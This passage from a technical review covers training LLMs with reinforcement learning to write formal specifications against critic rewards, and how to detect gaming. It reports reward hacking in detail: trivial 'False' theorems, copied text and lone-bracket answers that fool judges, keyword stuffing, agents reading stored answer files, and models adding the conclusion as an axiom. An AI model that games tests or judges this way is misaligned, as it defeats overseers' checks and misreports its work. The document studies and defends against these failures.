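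Training with the judges but without the tests also hurt the policy, though more slowly. After roughly 4,100 training problems, 24.3% of the policy's held-out specifications passed, compared with 34.9% for the full reward. The gap was larger when the same policies wrote code (34.4% against 65.0%), because judges reading a program often missed errors that running it would have revealed.

After full training, the larger policy's first attempts passed the criteria on 65.7% of held-out problems, up from 18.7%. Experts then read 100 specifications that the criteria had accepted and confirmed that 90 were correct. Given this sample, the true error rate among accepted specifications could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. All ten errors were in the precondition, perhaps partly because the reward tests each precondition on only three invalid inputs.

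*SpecRL*'s ablations used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the tests on wrong answers lowered the share of wrong answers that the model's specifications rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. The postcondition `false` explains the pattern, since it rejects every answer, right or wrong. *SpecRL*'s tests contain no right answers, so only the verifier stops the model from writing specifications that are too strong.

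### Gate or graded score

A critic can act as a *gate*, so that a rejected specification gets no more reward than a failed attempt, or it can contribute a *graded score*, so that a rejected specification still gets partial reward. The choice is harder in reinforcement learning than in filtering because partial reward can be enough to reinforce a bad specification.

In *AuXSpec*, a small change in the reward for tautological specifications can determine whether training discourages or encourages them. For example, in a group of 16 attempts where none passes, ten might not compile and earn 0.1 each, five might fail a test and earn 0.2 each, and one might be tautological. If the tautological attempt earns 0.1, it is below the group's average of 0.13, and training will make it less likely. If it earns 0.3, it is above the average of 0.14, and training will make it more likely, even though 0.3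 seems low. The team replayed its training data with both values and found that, at 0.3, tautological specifications had a positive advantage in groups where nothing passed.

The lower value puts a tautological specification that passes all the tests below a real attempt that fails them, even though the tautological one got further. The reward has to steer the policy away from shortcuts as well as measure progress, and a specification that avoids the task is worse for training than a real attempt with a mistake in it.

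A specification rejected for quality earns 0.4, more than any attempt that fails earlier, on the theory that many such specifications are nearly right. On hard problems, where nothing in the group passes, these specifications will often have a positive advantage. That is useful if the policy can fix the fault in a later attempt. But if the judge found a missing condition, training reinforces a specification that passes the tests and is still too weak. It would be safer to give 0.4 only for faults of form, and to give an unfaithful specification no more than a failed test earns.

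A continuous score works better when the policy can't easily raise it through wording alone. *SpecRL*'s fraction of rejected wrong answers and Ma and colleagues' fraction of proved obligations both come from running a program on cases fixed in advance. A language model's score from 0 to 1 also gives the policy a finer signal, but training then rewards any wording that raises the score without changing the specification's meaning.

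### Before or after the verifier

Running the critic last saves compute. In *AuXSpec*, about half of the larger policy's attempted specifications failed a mechanical stage, so they never needed a judge. This order also guards against specifications that are too strong, as *SpecRL*'s ablation showed.

But when the reward requires a proof first, it initially favors weak specifications. In *SpecRL*, a perfect specification whose proof fails receives a reward of 0.20, while a verified one that rejects a tenth of the wrong answers receives 0.55. The policy may therefore begin with specifications that are easy to prove and strengthen them later, which works only if slightly stronger ones still verify often enough for the policy to find them. AlphaVerus has a similar problem even without training, because weak translations are more likely to reach its screening checks.

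*AuXSpec* avoids this by leaving proofs out of the reward. The policy states the theorems it would have to prove but doesn't prove them, and tests check whether the specification behaves correctly. Weakening a postcondition to make a proof easier therefore doesn't increase the reward. However, the tests run on the executable postcondition, and the logical one could differ from it. After training, the team proved the two equivalent for 99.2% of the accepted specifications. Even so, in the project's benchmark of 300 problems, experts found nine cases where both versions contained the same misreading.

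Some checks should override the verifier regardless of the order in which they run. If the policy can edit the specification or insert an assumption, a proof may succeed through cheating, so the penalty for cheating has to exceed any reward for the proof. Comparing the specification's text with the original detects changes without a language model.

### False rejections when successes are rare

A critic that rejects a quarter of faithful specifications is only a nuisance when it filters finished output. In training, the damage depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the policy writes faithful specifications half the time, a group of 16 attempts will almost certainly include a faithful one that the critic accepts. If the policy succeeds only 2% of the time, 28% of groups contain a faithful specification, but only 21% contain one that the critic accepts. The critic therefore removes about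 a quarter of the groups that could have rewarded a faithful specification, on the tasks where the policy has the most to learn.

A false rejection can also train the model away from faithful specifications. If the critic rejects the only faithful specification in a group and accepts a weak one, the faithful one gets a negative advantage.

Running the critic several times and accepting on a single "yes", as Clover does, is especially risky when faithful specifications are rare. Suppose 2% of attempts are faithful, 20% are weak but pass every other check, and the rest fail. If the critic accepts 75% of the faithful specifications and 5% of the weak ones on each run, 40% of the attempts rewarded after one run will be weak. With ten independent runs, 80% will be weak.

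It is safer to make successes more common before relying on the critic. Before reinforcement learning, *AuXSpec* trained its policies on accepted examples, which raised the larger policy's success rate from 4.5% to 18.7%. It also gave the policies their own failed attempts to repair. Tan suggests starting with tasks that the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves.

Partial credit from earlier stages also helps. Even after *AuXSpec*'s preliminary training, 37% of the larger policy's groups and 47% of the smaller one's contained no specification that passed every check. The policies would have learned nothing from these groups under a pass-or-fail reward, but the staged reward still varied within more than 85% of them. Ma and colleagues' comparison suggests that partial credit matters more when the policy has to write both code and proof. Their graded reward beat the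 pass-or-fail version by 22.5 percentage points on that task, but by only 1.5 points when the policy had to add proof annotations to correct code.

Partial credit of this kind lets the critic reject anything doubtful, because the policy can still learn to compile, pass tests and prove obligations. The credit needs to be capped at a low value, though. Tan's policies earned 0.1 for any program that compiled, and some ended up producing templates that compiled and did nothing else.

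## Testing whether a trained model satisfies the critic instead of the intent

A miss rate measured before training can greatly underestimate how often the critic will miss weaknesses once it supplies the reward. Training can make even a very rare weakness dominant if the critic always misses it.

### How a rare blind spot takes over

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a policy's specifications are faithful. They are hard to prove, so the code verifies only 30% of the time, and the critic accepts 92% of those that verify. A faithful specification therefore earns an average reward of 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276. Another 0.5% belong to a family of weak specifications that the critic always misses. They are easy to prove and earn 0.9. The remaining 19.5% are also unfaithful, but the critic always catches them, so they earn nothing.

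Suppose also that each update multiplies the share of a behaviour, $s_i$, by e to the power of its reward, $r_i$, and then rescales the shares so that they sum to one:

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\,e^{r_i}}{\sum_j s_j\,e^{r_j}}.$$

Faithful specifications initially outnumber those in the missed family 160 to 1. Each update divides that ratio by $e^{0.9-0.276} \approx 1.87$, so the two are equally common after $\ln 160 / 0.624 \approx 8.1$ updates.

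| Updates | Faithful | Always missed | Always caught | Average reward | Critic's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.23 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 7% | 0.30 | 48% |
| 8 | 51% | 47% | 1% | 0.57 | 97% |
| 12 | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% | 0.85 | over 99% |

The critic never changes in this example. Its miss rate starts at 2.5%, lower than claimcheck's 5.5%, and rises because training removes the errors the critic can catch. The share of faithful specifications grows over the first four updates, so someone who audited the policy only during those updates would conclude that training was working.

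The blind spot matters because the specifications in it are much easier to prove. If the policy could prove all its faithful specifications, they would earn 0.92 and the weak family would never catch up. In real training, GRPO compares attempts within a group and one update changes many behaviours at once, so the figure of eight updates is not a forecast.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

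Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this kind of takeover in real training. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the only reward came from a language-model judge that compared each answer with a reference. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they multiplied how often the Qwen model produced each kind by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They scaled this product to the 256 responses in a training step to get each kind's *exposure*.

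The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six. The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. When Lyu and colleagues compared two judges on hard problems, using the same starting policies, the policies exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

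Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which fits the earlier point that shortcuts help most when few attempts earn a reward. A policy whose faithful specifications rarely verify also earns few rewards without shortcuts, so it too stands to gain from them.

The original policy wrote one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning. Without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. A policy that writes specifications may not need it, because models often leave out conditions on their own, but a compiler would reject a lone bracket. Exposure should still be a useful measure for specification critics, though nobody seems to have published it for different kinds of weak specification.

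### FormaRL's test for gaming

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy against a critic and then checked whether the policy had learned to game it. The policy translates mathematics problems into Lean theorem statements. The reward is 1 if the statement compiles and a direct judge finds it consistent with the problem, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge during training. The training set contained 859 problems without reference translations, and the main policy started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model.

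Training raised the share of statements that passed both checks from 4.0% to 26.2% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems that was part of the training data. On 1,000 new textbook problems, the share rose from 2.4% to 9.6%.

The reward needed both the judge and the compiler. Without the judge, the policy learned to answer every problem with the same theorem, whose conclusion was `False`. This theorem always compiled but never matched the problem. Without the compiler, the policy copied English text from the problem into its answer. The judge used for evaluation, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 74.7% of these answers as consistent, although its prompt included an instruction to reject anything in a strange format. Only 0.3% of the answers compiled. The judge was therefore easy to fool, but requiring answers to compile blocked this particular trick.

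To test the full reward, Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 samples from the trained policy and 100 from RAutoformalizer, a model they had not trained. For the statements that compiled, they compared their own verdicts with those of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by Qwen2.5-7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 points |
| Policy trained with both checks | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 points |

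If the policy had learned to satisfy the judge instead of the intent, the gap should have been larger in the second row. It wasn't, so Huang and colleagues concluded they had no evidence of gaming.

This reading is reasonable, but the test could have missed a sizable change. With 100 samples from each model, the 95% interval for the change in the gap extends at least nine points either way, so training could have widened the gap by about eight points. The sample sizes are also unclear, since 38.8% is not a possible share of exactly 100 samples. RAutoformalizer is a different model, so comparing the policy with it doesn't show how the policy itself changed. The review covered only one stage of training, and the paper does not mention hiding the source of each statement from the reviewers.

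The table also uses a different judge, Qwen2.5-7B, from the one that supplied the reward, DeepSeek-V3. The comparison would therefore miss any tricks the policy could have learned that worked only on DeepSeek-V3. Another experiment by Huang and colleagues partly addresses this problem. Three judges graded a second trained policy and RAutoformalizer on the same problems. On ProofNet, the trained policy led by 12.1 points according to Qwen2.5-7B, 10.5 according to GPT-4o and 9.2 according to DeepSeek-V3. A policy that had gamed DeepSeek-V3 should have had its largest lead under that judge. On the new textbook problems, however, the lead was only 0.3 points according to DeepSeek-V3, so it is doubtful that this policy improved on unfamiliar material.

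Even without gaming, the judge accepted 50.4% of the statements and people accepted 38.8%, so at least 23% of the statements the judge accepted were wrong.

### Weaker critics and short training

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with Qwen2.5-7B as the critic. Qwen2.5-7B missed 20.3% of the errors planted by a language model on ProofNet, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 6.5%. Training with the weaker critic produced a policy whose statements compiled more often (28.5% against 18.6% on the new problems), but those that compiled matched the problem less often (41% against 52%).

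Qwen2.5-7B graded both policies, including the one trained with it as the critic. Its verdicts therefore can't show whether that policy learned to exploit errors the critic misses. However, a policy that had thoroughly learned to exploit the critic would have scored far above 41%.

The training was also short, with about 10,300 attempts (three passes over 859 problems, four attempts each). A weakness present in 0.5% of attempts would have appeared about 50 times if its rate had not changed. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy was rewarded for a pattern between 234 and 804 times before it clearly began to exploit it, so a longer run of *FormaRL* might have ended differently.

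The result transfers only partly to program specifications. *FormaRL*'s policy writes a statement and puts a placeholder where the proof would go, so an easily proved statement earns no more than a difficult one. In the example above, the takeover happened because easily proved statements earned more. A reward that also requires verified code gives the policy a stronger incentive to weaken its specification, and *FormaRL* didn't test that case. *FormaRL* is closer to *AuXSpec*, which also left proofs out of its reward.

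### A second formalizer trained against a critic

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named *Re:Form*, trained models to write a Lean statement, criticise it and revise it. The final statement earned a reward if it compiled and the critic CriticLean-14B accepted it. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, graded these models' criticisms during training and was later the main judge for evaluation, so it was a second critic but not a completely independent one.

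Both critics also graded Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a comparison model from another project. The table shows how many percentage points higher the training critic's acceptance rate was than the second critic's.

| Benchmark | Problems | Comparison model | Trained 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| ProofNet | 186 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| PutnamBench | 644 | −2.1 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

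Gaming the critic should make the last column larger than the one before it. That happened on two benchmarks, but the difference on AIME comes from only four problems, and the last column is smaller on the other two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also improved results under the second critic, whose acceptance rate on PutnamBench rose from 49.4% to 57.3%.

People then reviewed the trained policy's 430 statements for miniF2F and ProofNet. On miniF2F, they accepted 86.1% and the training critic accepted 92.2%. On ProofNet, both accepted 69.4%. This is stronger evidence against severe gaming than *FormaRL*'s review, because the sample is larger and the comparison includes the critic that supplied the reward. But nobody reviewed the policy's statements from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the six-point gap on miniF2F grew during reinforcement learning.

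Chen and colleagues also had experts check the human-written statements in ProofNet, and the experts found errors in 38.5% of them. Huang and colleagues had treated these statements as correct, and *FormaRL*'s critic, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 76.8% of them. If both projects used the same version of ProofNet, only 61.5% of the statements were correct, so DeepSeek-V3 must have accepted at least about 40% of the faulty ones, roughly six times its miss rate on planted errors. The *FormaRL* policy would then have had many opportunities to get faulty statements past the critic, and the lack of visible gaming may be due more to the short training than to the critic.

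### A judge's favourite words

Gaming can also occur without changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to raise its score from a judge. In one case, an agent reviewed contracts for violations, and the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the optimizer exploited this by adding an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding violations.

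The evidence is a single case from a company's internal systems. Wahi doesn't give the number of contracts behind the two percentages, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. But the case shows that a judge's preference for particular wording can by itself produce a large false improvement.

A critic that reads only formal specifications is harder to fool with misleading text, because a builder can strip the comments and rename the variables first. The risk is greater when the policy also writes the docstring or an explanation of its specification. It could then learn to write "handles all edge cases, including empty input" above a specification that doesn't. Clover's docstring comparisons and any critic that reads comments would be vulnerable to this.

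### How often untrained models game a formalization

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for gaming in models that had not been trained against the check. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion true or false, or report that they could do neither. The researchers counted a translation as gaming if its errors allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed.

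When the models wrote the translation and proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models often reported uncertainty instead of forcing a proof, and their definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. In other runs, the prompt named the answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still usually gave up when the named answer was wrong. But the hint had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers given with it rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

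Splitting the task into two stages caused more problems. The models first wrote the axioms, then were told to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added new axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of the cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A text comparison detects these additions immediately.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem did not state that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it named the last summer Olympics, which made the proof trivial. The judge missed this error, and comparing the stages could not have caught it, because nothing changed between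 them.

For program specifications, an added axiom corresponds to an `assume` statement or an extra precondition, which existing checks can block. The mistranslated premise is closer to a specification that was weak from the start. The study suggests that capable models rarely take deliberate-looking shortcuts at first, but neither model received a reward for successful proofs. As the example shows, a low starting rate gives little protection if the reward is high enough.

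### Why the training record can't settle the question

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed when reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Let p be the share of outputs that the check accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct output, the share of outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). It falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

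The left side is the drop in correct, accepted outputs because a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong, and the right side is the gain from accepting more outputs. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

Two effects can increase q. First, wrong outputs influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so a growing share reinforces itself. Second, learning to write correct outputs instead of rejected ones can also make the wrong outputs that pass more likely. For example, a policy that learns to write tidy, well-formed postconditions also gets better at writing weak ones.

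Moya and colleagues then proved that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone, which consists of prompts, outputs, verdicts and quantities calculated from them. The record would be the same whether every accepted output was correct or some were wrong, because the check returns the same verdicts either way. A builder therefore needs evidence of correctness that doesn't come from the critic.

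One experiment showed that a model can learn to satisfy the verifier instead of the intent. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues then checked whether some of the accepted answers were correct and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. With a quarter of the accepted answers audited, 95.2% of the final answers were correct. The experiment made gaming easy, since the model had learned to copy the hint in about 30% of its preliminary training examples. Auditing was also easy, because a program could check the digits. Labeling specifications takes far more work, and real specification critics do reject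 faithful specifications, which the theory assumes never happens. Training on specifications would still need outside evidence, but it probably wouldn't reach the same 95.2%.

### A procedure for detecting gaming

Testing begins before training, when the builder samples specifications from the starting policy (Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 outputs), groups the faulty ones by type of fault, and measures how often the critic accepts each type. Training is most likely to exploit a common fault that the critic often accepts, even if the critic's overall miss rate is low.

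The builder then saves the policy at several points, including before training starts, and applies the same measurements to each.

| Measurement | Pattern if the policy is improving | Pattern if it is gaming the critic |
|---|---|---|
| A second critic never used in training | Its acceptance rate rises along with the training critic's | The training critic's rate rises while the second critic's stays flat or falls |
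| Hidden executable tests | Accepted specifications pass at least as often as before | Accepted specifications increasingly allow wrong outputs or exclude valid inputs |
| Blind human review of accepted specifications | The unfaithful share stays level or falls | The unfaithful share rises from one checkpoint to the next |
| Length and repetition | Specifications continue to vary with the task | The same short clauses or stock phrases appear for unrelated tasks |

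**The second critic** should come from a different developer than the training critic and preferably work differently, for example by back-translation if the training critic is a direct judge. Lyu and colleagues' results show how much a second model can help. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, while another, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4%. A widening gap between the two critics doesn't prove gaming, because the second critic may wrongly reject valid specifications written in an unfamiliar style. Human review of the disputed specifications can settle which critic is right.

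Hidden tests should include the wrong outputs and invalid inputs that Verus-SpecGym uses, on tasks not used in training. The people adjusting the reward should see only the overall pass rate, as in Wahi's system, because details of a failed test would help the optimizer fit the test. Choosing the checkpoint with the best hidden score also makes the tests less independent, so the builder needs another set of tests for the final estimate.

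Human reviewers should see specifications from all checkpoints in random order, with some rejected ones mixed in, and without the critic's verdicts. Reading 100 accepted specifications per checkpoint gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unfaithful share from 10% to 25%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with the same reliability takes about 700 per checkpoint, so the tests are better suited to detecting small changes. Review is still essential because both critics and the tests can share a misunderstanding. If all the automatic measures improve while reviewers find more unfaithful specifications, a shared misunderstanding is the likely reason.

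Tracking output length and repetition takes the least compute of these checks and can run at every step. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained against a much larger Qwen judge collapsed into openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. The same check would reveal *FormaRL*'s repeated theorem and the templates that Tan found. But it can both miss problems and raise false alarms. The optimizer in Wahi's system made explanations longer, and *ReForm*'s outputs doubled in length during training that seems to have been sound. A sudden change is a reason to read the outputs, but steady length doesn't prove that the model is satisfying the intent.

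Wahi also suggests planting *canaries*, test cases that a system can pass only by cheating. They exposed agents that had been reading stored answers. The agents scored 100% on a contract suite, including one impossible case, but 68.1% once they lost access to the answer files. For a policy that writes a specification and verified code, a natural canary is a requirement that no program can meet, such as "return an element of this non-empty array that is larger than every element". No program can be verified against a faithful specification of that requirement, so if the policy starts earning reward on such tasks, it must have weakened the specification or bypassed the proof.

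Evaluators should report results on hard tasks separately for all these measurements. Gaming is likely to start on those tasks, and an average over mostly easy tasks could hide it for a long time.

### Updating the critic during training

If a policy learns to exploit a critic, one response is to retrain the critic on the policy's latest outputs. Two systems from other areas do this. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's recent outputs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, which trains the policy and the reward model together.

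A critic that stays fixed faces more and more specifications unlike those it was tested on, which is a reason to update it. In the illustrative example, the critic's miss rate rose from 2.5% to 97% even though the critic didn't change. A few dozen labelled examples from the family of specifications it missed might have been enough to fix the problem early.

But closing one loophole may only lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated some runs with a fixed rule that blocked one pattern. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Changing a critic's instructions may also fail to fix it. Wahi rewrote a code-quality judge's scoring rules four times, and its exact agreement with reference scores never rose above the original 46.3%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement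 to 51.9%, a gain of only three of the 54 code repositories.

Updating the critic also makes the training record harder to interpret. A drop in reward may mean that the policy got worse or that the critic got stricter. A critic that learns to reject one kind of weak specification may also begin to reject similar faithful ones. An update based only on the critic's verdicts adds no information about correctness, so by Moya and colleagues' argument it can't be relied on to remove the critic's errors.

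The safest compromise is to keep the critic fixed for a period of training, then update it with specifications that people or hidden tests have shown to be unfaithful, along with faithful ones of similar form. The builder should rescore the saved checkpoints with each new version so that their rewards are comparable. The second critic, the hidden tests and the instructions for human reviewers should stay the same throughout, because the builder can't measure how much the policy has changed using checks that change with it.
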